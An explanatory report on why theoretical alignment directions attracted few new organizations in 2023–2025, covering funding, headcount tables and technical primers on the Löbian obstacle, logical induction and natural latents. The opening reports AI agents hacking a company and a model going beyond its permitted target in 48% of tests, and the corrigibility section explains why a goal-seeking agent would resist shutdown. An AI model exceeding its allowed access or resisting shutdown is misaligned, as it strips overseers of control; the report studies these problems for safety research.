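# Alignment Research Directions That Attracted Few New Organizations, 2023–2025

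## What it takes for a research direction to gain an organization

AI alignment research studies how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the aim as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. In one alignment failure, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the commercial product, did so 48% of the time, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did, as OpenAI reported in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026).

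Incremental alignment work makes current and next-generation models behave better, without a claim that the method works at every level of capability. AISI cautions that methods that suit today's models may fail as systems become more capable and autonomous, and much of the field's theoretical work starts from that worry.

Five research directions drew few new organizations between 2023 and 2025. A research direction here is a group of projects that share a problem and an approach to it. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and self-modification are. The theory of scalable oversight studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where people cannot check. Multi-agent safety aims to prevent harm from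 interactions between AI systems, including systems that are safe alone. The theory of value learning studies how a machine could use people's behavior, choices or statements to infer what they want. In the same period, founders started dozens of AI safety organizations for other purposes, mostly to test what models can do (evaluations), to study the computations inside them (interpretability), or to make language models safer.

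### Who does the research and who pays for it

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that technical AI safety, which includes alignment and related fields such as AI security, employed the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers. Some work at companies that build AI models, such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Others work in university groups, government bodies such as AISI, independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research, or small firms such as the interpretability company Goodfire.

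McAleese's estimate leaves out some researchers. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group that McAleese had put at 10 FTEs, thought 18 was more accurate and added that many academics do safety research without belonging to a group that describes itself as working on "AI safety". McAleese agreed that the figure measures staff at AI safety organizations. A direction can therefore have researchers but no organization, so the lack of an organization is only indirect evidence that the work isn't being done.

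Most independent groups depend on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor in the field and spends mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's money, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began with Jaan Tallinn's money, takes applications from anyone, but several large funders do not. The Astralis Foundation accepts no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic finds most grantees itself and leaves most proposals unanswered.

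### A problem, a payer and a leader

Here, a new organization means a separately named group with its own staff and budget, founded between 2023 and 2025. A new team inside Google DeepMind or a university does not count, even if it does the same research. Founding an organization requires a problem its staff can make progress on, a funder, and someone willing and able to lead.

The problem has to produce visible results before the initial funding runs out. Coefficient Giving's starting grants for founders now last 9 to 18 months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. That is a short time for a mathematical program, which may take years to produce its first useful theorem.

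Funders have to commit to a new organization before it has a track record, and they treat that as a separate decision from paying for research. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy working primarily on grants for technical research. In a comment on Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to retrain or do a PhD. A researcher in a neglected direction could therefore have a grant and be making progress but still have no realistic way to hire four colleagues.

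Coefficient Giving wants leaders who can hire, raise money and manage, and who can set direction without revenue as a signal in a field where experts disagree on fundamental assumptions. People disagree about how much research ability this takes. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Ryan Kidd, 2025) argued that the field gives researchers too much status relative to people who build institutions. Oliver Habryka replied in the comments that the best organizations seem to come from people who wrote a lot and developed their own model of the problems, but called even this a poor predictor. Habryka's standard seems more relevant for agent foundations or the theory of oversight, because a manager who cannot tell a promising proof strategy from a dead end has little else to guide decisions. That leaves few candidates, since a leader must be good enough to do the theory and willing to stop doing most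 of it.

### Three explanations

If one of those three ingredients was missing, the gap has an explanation, and each explanation comes with predictions.

*Low tractability.* Tractability is how much progress additional money or labor would produce on a problem. Under this explanation, a competent and well-paid team would have made too little progress to justify founding an organization. If so, experts should rate progress unlikely, and people already in the field should leave it. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) measured the first by asking experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that about $10 million of extra money over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" in a given area. The obvious example of the second is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest agent foundations group on McAleese's list, which had become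 a policy organization by the time of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024).

Under the *missing funders* explanation, the problem was workable and people with credible plans were ready to lead, but nobody funded them. This includes cases where money exists but no grantmaker has time to award it, since the would-be founder goes unfunded either way. The explanation predicts that funders refuse credible proposals, and that organizations appear soon after money becomes available, because the founders were already waiting.

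Refusals support the explanation only if the proposals were credible. AISI's Alignment Project, a fund that draws on governments, companies and philanthropies, received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The 700 or so rejected at the first screening are weak evidence, as many may have been poor or off topic. The 41 that passed a check on feasibility and team capability but were not funded are better evidence. But AISI gave no reasons for those refusals, and with applications coming from 466 institutions, probably few of them were plans for a new one.

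A direction may lack an organization because nobody both able and willing came forward to lead one, even though the problem was workable and a funder was ready. If this explanation is right, we would expect to see unspent money and funders searching for leaders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Luke Muehlhauser (2025) described such a search at Coefficient Giving, called active grantmaking, in which the funder works out what organization should exist, recruits a suitable founder and persuades that person to take the money. Muehlhauser attributed most gaps in AI safety to a lack of promising applications. But the post's examples, such as policy work in neglected countries and tools for tracking incidents, included none of the five directions.

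### Why the explanations are hard to separate

A rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether the funder lacked money or had little faith in the problem. Funders' doubts can also look like a shortage of founders, even to the funders themselves. A grantmaker who doubts that anyone can make progress on agent foundations will judge few applications in that area promising, and may sincerely report that too few founders are applying.

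Expert ratings do not clearly show whether a problem is unsolvable at present or needs more money and time. O'Brien and colleagues found eight areas, including eliciting latent knowledge, that respondents rated highly important but not tractable. But the survey question assumed $10 million in funding over two years, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas probably need larger programs over more years. A low score is equally consistent with a problem that nobody can solve at present and one that could be solved with $100 million over a decade. In the second case, what is missing is a funder able to commit that much money for that long.

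Expecting to be refused funding also deters founders. Hobbhahn, who had just started the evaluations group Apollo Research, suspected a "stand-off" in 2023 in which funders waited for good opportunities while potential founders held back because money was tightening. EA Funds, announcing a new fund for early-stage projects in 2026, similarly argued that the number of people who try to found something depends partly on what they risk by trying, and that most must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. A commenter on *How to turn money into AI safety* imagined applicants who, after each rejection, drift toward whatever they guess the grantmakers want. If that happens often, someone who would have founded a value learning group founds an evaluations group instead, and value learning appears to lack interest because no one submitted a proposal that could be refused. This is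 conjecture, though plausible, and funders who accept no applications make the problem worse because they have no refusals to count.

Unspent money is also ambiguous, because it can result from a shortage of either funders or founders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, attributed unspent money to having very few advisors who could vet projects and headhunt founders. Under the definitions above, a backlog of unvetted projects is a shortage of funders, and a failed headhunt is a shortage of founders.

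Evidence from a single funder can fit two explanations at once. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders with a bounty for successful referrals, reasoning that "top talent is the bottleneck". The same month, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it expected to keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, and named staff time as the main limit on its impact. Both accounts can be true if founders are scarce in some directions and grantmakers' attention is scarce in others. Statements about AI safety as a whole therefore cannot show what happened in any one direction.

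### An invented example

Suppose a research direction has 10 people who could lead an organization, four of them apply for money, and the only funder backs one. More money would help if the funder thinks all four applicants are good but can afford only one grant. If it could already afford ten grants but finds only one of the four good enough, a larger budget wouldn't lead it to fund the other three.

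| Change | People who apply | Organizations if the funder can afford one grant | Organizations if money is ample but 1 in 4 is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 possible founders instead of 10 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 of the 10 apply instead of 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Twice the money | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Doubling the number of founders, or their willingness to apply, adds no organizations when money is short, and doubling the money adds none when it is already ample. (The table optimistically assumes that the extra applicants are as good as the first four.) The last column covers two different situations. If the three rejected applicants were poor leaders, the direction lacked suitable founders. If they were good leaders but the funder thought the problem hopeless, the explanation is low tractability, or at least the funder's belief in it. In the second case, if the funder came to think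 half the applicants were worth backing, two organizations would form with the same money and the same founders.

The table treats each person's decision to apply as fixed, but in practice it would change with the funding available. Suppose the poorer funder gets money for a second grant. The original four applicants' odds rise from one in four to one in two, and two more people decide that leaving their jobs is worth the risk. Six people now apply and two get grants, so refusals rise from three to four even though funding has doubled. If there were no money and all ten people knew it, nobody would apply or be refused, and the direction would look as if it had no founders.

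Tractability can affect every number at once. If a new result made the problem easier and raised each quantity in the version with ample money by half, 15 people could lead, 60% of them would apply, and the funder would back three in eight applicants. That gives 15 × 0.6 × 0.375, or between three and four organizations instead of one. An observer would see more founders, applications and grants, and could easily credit any of them with the change.

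## How many new organizations each direction gained

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is based on a list of organizations that also shows what the new ones work on. McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organizations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. The technical part of the list has 70 rows, each with a founding year, a single category and a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs).

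Thirty rows in McAleese's list have a founding year between 2023 and 2025. They add up to 243 FTEs: 136 at groups founded in 2023, 83 at groups founded in 2024 and 24 at groups founded in 2025. These are staff numbers from 2025, not from when the groups were founded. McAleese compiled the list in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the last few months of the period.

| Category in McAleese's list | New entries | FTEs |
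|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| Interpretability | 7 | 65 |
| Safety of language models | 6 | 20 |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 2 | 20 |
| AI security | 4 | 18 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 1 | 3 |
| Value learning | 1 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 |
| Five other categories, one entry each | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 30 | 243 |

Evaluations and interpretability account for 165 of the 243 FTEs, or 68%. All 100 FTEs in evaluations are at three organizations: AISI has 50, METR (which measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own) has 31, and Apollo Research has 19.

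The five neglected directions gained three organizations with 7 FTEs, about 3% of the total. These were Orthogonal, a European nonprofit announced in *Orthogonal*, in agent foundations; the Meaning Alignment Institute in value learning; and Softmax in multi-agent safety. McAleese has no category for scalable oversight or for eliciting latent knowledge. The closest category is "theoretical AI safety research", whose only member, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was founded in 2021.

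The 3% exaggerates the gap somewhat, because most new groups are tiny whatever they work on. Half of the 30 have three FTEs or fewer, while the five largest (AISI, METR, Goodfire, Apollo and the interpretability group Transluce) have 144 between them. Without those five, the neglected directions have 7 of 99 FTEs, or 7%. By number of groups, the neglected directions did about as well as before 2023. They account for 3 of the 30 new groups (10%) and 5 of the 40 older ones (12.5%), and with so few groups that difference is not meaningful. The five older groups are MIRI, ARC, Vincent Conitzer's multi-agent group, and the agent foundations groups CORAL and Dovetail Research. The clearer difference is that no new group in these directions grew to the size of METR or Goodfire.

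Agent foundations probably shrank. McAleese lists MIRI's technical research, with 10 FTEs, as closed in 2024, though MIRI kept a very small alignment team. Orthogonal's single FTE offsets little of that loss.

### Labels, dates and missing people

McAleese's list has some small errors. The rows sum to 649 FTEs, but the stated total is 645 in one version of the post and 629 in another, and Apart Research appears twice. An error of a few FTEs in evaluations would not matter here, but overlooking a single group can matter a lot for a neglected direction. Softmax, for example, is the only new organization listed for multi-agent safety, and it appears in the last row, out of date order, probably because McAleese added it after readers pointed out omissions.

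Giving each organization a single label causes more trouble. McAleese puts scalable oversight in the miscellaneous category, so that category could include a new oversight group. Neither of its two new entries is one. The London Initiative for AI Safety provides offices and programs for other researchers, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, aims to build AI that makes predictions without acting as an agent.

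Three groups under other labels do work that overlaps with the neglected directions:

- Timaeus, which McAleese files under interpretability, studies the mathematics of how structure forms inside a model during training.
- ACS, short for Alignment of Complex Systems, studies systems in which people and AIs interact. McAleese calls it interdisciplinary.
- Cadenza Labs, under language model safety, tries to detect when a model states something it internally represents as false, which is close to eliciting latent knowledge.

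AISI is harder to correct for. McAleese counts all 50 of its FTEs as evaluations, but AISI also had an Alignment Team, which ran the £30 million Alignment Project. In June 2026, people from that team and from Timaeus launched a large nonprofit for theoretical and experimental work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They announced it under its original name in *Sequent* and renamed it Resolution two weeks later (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). The launch came too late to count for 2023–2025, but its founders had worked on alignment theory during that period at organizations that the table above lists under evaluations and interpretability.

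Some founding dates are also doubtful. McAleese dates Dovetail to 2022, but its research fellowship seems to have started around 2024 or 2025. If Dovetail itself was founded then, agent foundations gained a second new organization, five times the size of the first.

There are errors in the other direction as well. Three of the 30 rows should arguably go because they are parts of existing institutions: Meta's safety team, Shi Feng's research group at George Washington University, and a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). (By the same standard ACS, which belongs to a university in Prague, is a doubtful addition.)

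| Way of counting | New groups, all directions | FTEs | Groups in the five directions | Their FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's labels | 30 | 243 | 3 | 7 | 3% |
| Without Meta, Feng and ARIA | 27 | 234 | 3 | 7 | 3% |
| McAleese's labels, plus Timaeus, ACS and Cadenza Labs | 30 | 243 | 6 | 23 | 9% |
| The same, plus Dovetail | 31 | 248 | 7 | 28 | 11% |

The last row is a high estimate because it counts everyone at Timaeus and Cadenza Labs as working on a neglected direction. Even so, five directions together have 28 FTEs, fewer than METR alone.

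The list leaves out many academics, as well as researchers who split their time between areas such as benchmarking language models and developing alignment methods. A commenter suggested adding Chinese research institutes and American university initiatives that use the name "responsible AI". These omissions probably affect multi-agent safety and value learning most. University game theorists and roboticists have long studied strategic interaction and learning from human behavior, but few would call their work AI safety. Adding them would considerably increase the number of researchers in both directions but wouldn't add many new organizations.

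### What the AI companies covered

Founders may also have avoided a direction because the companies that build AI models were already working on it. McAleese's list is little help in checking this. It has 40 FTEs for Anthropic (all under interpretability), 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. The 2025 edition of the shallow review of technical AI safety gives a much higher figure: more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" for iterative alignment alone, mostly on the company teams that train models further after their initial training.

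Papers give a better idea of what the companies' researchers work on. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it could help reduce large-scale risks from misuse or accidents and either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. They put each paper in the category that fit it best.

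Human feedback had 31 papers, interpretability 19, robustness 10 and safety evaluations 9. The remaining 11 were on power-seeking (3), honesty (3), safety by design (2), unlearning (2) and model organisms (1), which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. There were no papers on multi-agent safety, and none on control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

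These categories don't match the five directions exactly, but they set upper limits for some of them. Agent foundations falls under safety by design, so the companies published at most two papers mainly about it in 31 months. Eliciting latent knowledge falls under honesty, so they published at most three mainly about that. Value learning has no such limit because its methods are split across categories. Delaney and colleagues put cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine is uncertain what a person wants and has to find out by interacting with them, under power-seeking. Training a model on human ratings, a simple form of value learning, falls under human feedback. That category also includes debate, a scalable oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, so its 31 papers are weak evidence of how much theory of oversight the companies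 produced.

The zero for multi-agent safety is too low, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. Google DeepMind has a game theory and multi-agent research team, and its staff developed Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments that test whether AI agents cooperate. Some of this work was missing from the dataset because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. The team doesn't describe its research in terms of safety, so it is unclear how much of it should count as safety research.

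Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company gains from each kind of research, through its reputation, compliance with regulation or more useful products. Training on human ratings can help with all of these, because it makes chatbots less offensive and better at following requests. The neglected directions offer a company less:

- Debate needs years of further research before it can improve a product, and companies prefer techniques that pay off sooner.
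- Agent foundations is unlikely to make current or near-future models more useful, and regulators can't easily mandate research this speculative.
- Eliciting latent knowledge could make models more truthful, which customers would value, but much of the research is still very theoretical.
- A machine that remains uncertain about what people want may be less able to pursue a goal over a long period, and much of the expected commercial value of AI agents depends on that.
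- When several companies' systems cause harm together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so neither reputation nor regulation pushes any one company to prevent it. Useful products are a better incentive here, since companies are deploying more agents that have to deal with one another.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Delaney and colleagues left out what companies' leaders and staff care about. Their own data contain some evidence that this matters. Interpretability had the second most papers, even though it does little for a company's public image and only indirectly improves its products. Anthropic wrote 12 of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the company's values and history may explain this better than its incentives do.

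Delaney and colleagues expected companies to remain reluctant to take up multi-agent safety and safety by design, and suggested that both might progress slowly without money or work from governments, philanthropists or academics. Safety by design did get government money when ARIA put £59 million into research on AI systems with mathematical guarantees, although McAleese lists ARIA with one FTE. Delaney and colleagues note this funding but mention nothing comparable for agent foundations, which is in the same category.

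Control had no company papers either, but Delaney and colleagues thought companies would take it up if outside researchers showed that it was promising. The 2025 shallow review lists 22 publications on control, from companies and others. McAleese lists only one new organization for it, Luthien, with one FTE. Control could grow quickly with almost no new organizations because Redwood Research, founded in 2021, had already developed the idea and other existing groups could adopt it.

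*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a later count, also includes universities. It covers January 2020 to March 2025 and, after adjusting for authorship, finds 255 papers on safety and reliability from companies (20% of their papers on generative AI) and 438 from universities (14%). The companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, and research on the safety of AI agents was "notably absent". If companies published little on the safety of single agents, they probably published even less on several agents interacting. The count doesn't separate theoretical from practical alignment work, so it can't be used to update the figures for the other four directions.

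### Who counts as working on alignment

In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, who both work in AI safety, wrote in *PSA* that almost nobody was working on alignment. They wrote the post after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the field was working directly on how to align superintelligence. They counted only ARC, probably the newly announced Sequent, and some scattered people at universities or working independently. Most others did work that might help indirectly, such as testing capabilities, assessing risks or advising on policy.

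They later called the original title "unnecessarily provocative" and narrowed the claim to people working directly on aligning superintelligent systems. The edited version of *PSA* also adds the parts of Google DeepMind that work on agent foundations and debate. Commenters named other omissions, including CORAL, MIRI, Softmax and Geodesic. Geodesic, a group from 2025, looks for better-aligned starting points for reinforcement learning.

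Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, replied that there were probably "a few hundred people" doing direct alignment work. His estimate includes people who study how to supervise models on hard tasks, how a model's training carries over to new situations, and what happens inside it. He thought funders and researchers had invested much more in incremental improvements than in methods meant to work at any level of capability, partly because many hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and go on from there. He said it would be "a definitional stretch" to refuse to call that work alignment.

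Christiano largely agreed with the post that theory is neglected. He replied that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists underrate foundational work, and that incremental methods have a real chance of failing if AI begins to improve very rapidly. But he objected to treating the incremental work as irrelevant to superintelligence.

Nguyen and Barnett's boundary is also hard to apply consistently. One commenter asked why they counted ARC, whose research is arguably a speculative kind of interpretability, but not people who build on current interpretability methods. Another thought debate belonged with the practical work they excluded, because it only produces rewards for training and won't work at every level of capability. Excluding debate would remove most of the scalable oversight work from their list.

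The two estimates are compatible because they use different definitions. In McAleese's list, the active groups under agent foundations and theory (ARC, CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal) have 12 FTEs in total, which is close to "almost nobody". Adding the people who improve current models or study their failures could easily bring the number into the hundreds, although Christiano gave no breakdown. Neither estimate helps much with multi-agent safety or value learning, because Nguyen and Barnett name no group in either direction and Christiano's reply mentions neither direction.

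### Publications without organizations

*Brainrot* (2026) counts more than 2,000 papers on AI safety at leading machine learning and language conferences in 2025, compared with about 600 in 2022. Much of the increase is due to the growth of the conferences, since the share of safety papers rose only from 9% to 12%. Its definition of safety is also very broad, and the largest topic is "information hazards". The figures show how much safety research comes from people outside the organizations on McAleese's list, but they include no counts for the five directions.

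The 2025 shallow review is more useful here because it sorts publications by research agenda. According to its *Methodology* page, it covers the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers searched for papers that mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and added the work of about 120 safety researchers and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They used language models to filter more than 3,000 links and went through the links that remained by hand.

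The next table compares the number of publications with McAleese's count of new organizations. In the table, agent foundations includes three closely related agendas: self-modifying agents, natural abstractions (a theory of which concepts different minds share) and the learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents). Scalable oversight includes both debate and proofs that a safety method would work given enough data, training time and model capacity.

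| Direction | New organizations, 2023–2025 | Their FTEs | Publications in the 2025 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Theory of scalable oversight | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Multi-agent safety | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| Value learning | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 183 |
| Interpretability, without latent knowledge | 7 | 65 | 193 |

The five directions have 78 publications, about 9% of the roughly 830 entries in the review, compared with 3% of the FTEs at new organizations. The 78 is approximate because the reviewers let a publication appear under more than one agenda and the lists contain errors. Staff at the company AE Studio, for instance, found that the three entries for their own research had invented titles. The reviewers also say that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so they probably undercount the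 theoretical directions. The review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, but this doesn't establish a trend because the reviewers also searched harder.

The contrast between publications and organizations is especially clear in multi-agent safety, which has only one small new organization but more than twice as many publications as the theory of scalable oversight. Most of this research must therefore come from universities, companies and older groups. The publication count would be 62 if it included everything under the review's new heading "multi-agent first", but that heading also covers other questions, such as whose values an AI system should follow.

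Agent foundations has 30 publications, even though the active groups McAleese lists for it have only 8 FTEs. Independent researchers and academics probably wrote many of them. Many may be forum posts, which take less work than conference papers, so comparing publication counts with multi-agent safety probably overstates the size of agent foundations.

Most work on latent knowledge is done within interpretability, where the review lists it alongside 11 publications on detecting lies and deception. Someone who wanted to pursue it could join one of the new interpretability groups instead of founding another. Someone interested in the theory of scalable oversight could similarly work at AISI or Google DeepMind, but had fewer places to choose from.

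Value learning has the fewest publications. The five in the table are about assistance games, a family of methods that includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The review lists another 11 under the safety of reinforcement learning, some of them about how a machine learns what to pursue, and McAleese uses a similar label for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Part of the direction may also be missing from the count because it succeeded. Training on human ratings became a standard way to make chatbots, and the review counts it under iterative alignment, which has 500 or more FTEs.

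## Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations want a theory of agents that applies to any design, including ones not yet built. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes a plan that starts with understanding agents rigorously, then moves to working out what alignment requires and what is impossible. The last stage, which is still a long way off, is to use that knowledge to design systems that stay safe when they examine and modify themselves.

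Standard decision theory treats the agent as separate from a world that it observes, acts on, and can in principle model completely. A real AI system is a program on a computer inside the world it models. It is too small to hold a complete model of that world, other things in the world can change it, and it may be able to read its own code. Researchers call this embedded agency, and it can make reasoning that looks sound go wrong. Suppose a program that can read its own code must choose between $5 and $10, and takes whichever option it can prove pays more. If it first finds a proof that it will take the $5, then the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half always counts as true. The $5 then provably pays more, so the program takes it, which makes the original proof correct.

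A related problem is logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1. This rules out assigning a 10% probability to some distant digit of pi being a 7, even though that is the best estimate for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. Every real reasoner faces this problem, because none has time to work out everything that follows from what it knows.

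Corrigibility means accepting correction or shutdown. An agent that cares only about a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and rewarding it for accepting shutdown doesn't easily fix this. If finishing a task is worth 10 points to the agent and shutdown is worth 5, it will keep people away from the off switch, but if shutdown is worth 15, it will try to get them to press it. At exactly 10 it has no preference, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. The 2025 review lists 19 publications under corrigibility, separately from those on agent foundations. One of them, *Serious Flaws in CAST*, is by Max Harms, who had proposed the approach it criticizes.

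The remaining problem is how an AI system that can improve itself, or build a better system, can tell whether its successor will still be safe. The field's best-known negative result concerns this problem.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013. They considered an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, which contains basic arithmetic and a description of the world. S(a) means "action a is safe" and □P means "T proves P". T can express □P because a proof is a finite string of symbols, which arithmetic can encode as a number.

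The agent now designs a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict what the successor will do, since the successor will find proofs that the agent has not found. It therefore has to approve the successor on general grounds, with an argument in two parts:

- If the successor takes action a, then it has proved that a is safe, so □S(a). The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
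- If □S(a), then S(a).

The agent needs a proof of the second part inside T. Although the agent already relies on T every time it acts, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out such a proof in every interesting case. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. In other words, T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only when T can already prove P.

To see why, suppose that T proves □P → P. A construction due to Kurt Gödel gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P, which means "if T proves L, then P".

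1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, then T can check that proof, so T proves □L.
3. Together these mean that if T proves L, T proves P. T can carry out this argument itself, so T proves □L → □P.
4. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it also proves □L → P.
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T can check its proof of L, so T proves □L. Combined with step 4, this gives a proof of P.

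When P is S(a), if T proved □S(a) → S(a) for every action a, it would prove that every action is safe, including releasing a pathogen, so a proof of safety in T would be worthless. An agent with a reliable proof system can approve a successor's action that it has already proved safe, but then it gains nothing from the successor's ability to find new proofs.

One workaround is to give the agent a stronger system, made of T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. The agent can then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only one that uses a system weaker than T. An agent that starts 100 levels up can approve a chain of at most 100 successors, each using a weaker system than the one before, even though the successors are meant to be improvements.

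No current AI system chooses actions by searching for formal proofs, so the theorem doesn't directly limit any of them. It shows that one natural standard of trust, complete certainty by proof, is too strict for an agent to apply to its equals. Any theory of safe self-improvement needs a weaker standard that still excludes dangerous successors.

### What logical induction repairs

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for beliefs in 2016. Their method, logical induction, works like a betting market on mathematical statements. Each day, an algorithm sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement, which pays $1 if the statement is true, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

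Several useful properties follow from this condition. Prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If provable statements follow a pattern, the market eventually prices them near 1 before anyone has proved them individually. If the digits of pi have no pattern that a quick calculation can detect, the market prices each possible digit at about 10%.

A logical inductor also has a form of self-trust. If it learns that it will later assign a statement a probability above 90%, it assigns that statement a probability of at least roughly 90% now. It becomes nearly certain that T has no short proof of a contradiction, where the limit on length can grow as fast as any computable function. It never becomes certain that T is consistent, which is how it avoids conflict with Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

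Logical induction largely solves the problem of trusting one's own later beliefs, but much of the original problem remains. The guarantee covers the same algorithm on a later day, but an agent may want to build a successor with a different design. Logical induction also sets prices without choosing actions, so an agent that uses it still has to reason about options it won't take, as in the $5 and $10 example. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no practical limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

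Later research on "tiling agents" takes up the question of successors again. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski asks when agents that can modify themselves will preserve properties such as safety and, more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. An answer could apply both to people deciding whether to trust an AI system and to an AI system deciding whether to trust its successor. Tiling allows a successor to change everything except the safety properties. The difficulty is that an agent can't predict in detail what something at least as intelligent as itself will do, so its trust has to rest on general principles. The 2025 review lists four publications on tiling, two of them Demski's, and estimates that between one and ten FTEs work on it.

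### Natural latents

A newer program addresses the possibility that people might specify a goal in terms of human concepts, such as "healthy", when the AI system uses different concepts. *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives conditions that guarantee a translation between two sets of concepts.

A latent is something a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly. Take two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. In the simplest version, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

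- *Mediation:* once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy:* you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose a bag contains 11 coins whose chances of heads are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Someone draws one and flips it 2,000 times. X₁ is the first 1,000 flips and X₂ is the rest. The coin's chance of heads is a natural latent, at least approximately, because if you know it, X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂, and either X₁ or X₂ alone is almost always enough to identify the coin.

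The main theorem concerns two agents that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. If the first agent's latent A satisfies mediation and the second agent's latent B satisfies redundancy, then B is a function of A.

In the proof, X₁ and X₂ each determine B by redundancy, and they are independent given A by mediation. So, given A, the value of B calculated from X₁ is independent of the value calculated from X₂. These are the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so A determines B. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept even if they name it differently.

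The result also holds approximately when its conditions are nearly met, which matters because few real concepts would meet them exactly. Measured in bits, the uncertainty about B given A is at most the sum of three quantities: the information X₁ and X₂ still share given A, the uncertainty about B given X₁, and the uncertainty about B given X₂.

The theorem does not establish that the concepts people care about are natural latents. "Coin" and "tree" plausibly are, since many separate observations of a coin or a tree give the same information about it. "What this person would want on reflection" is a much harder case. The theorem also requires the agents to agree on their predictions, and an AI system far better than people at prediction would not agree with them. Some of the basic mathematics is also unfinished, and Dovetail (2025) offered a question about deterministic natural latents as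 a possible project for its research fellows.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory that covers both people and AI systems, defines what it means for two agents to be aligned, and leads to requirements for training. One of its main tools, infra-Bayesianism, is meant for embedded agents, which can't model their whole world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such probability distributions, so it can specify that a bridge holds ten tonnes while leaving open who will cross it. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the set.

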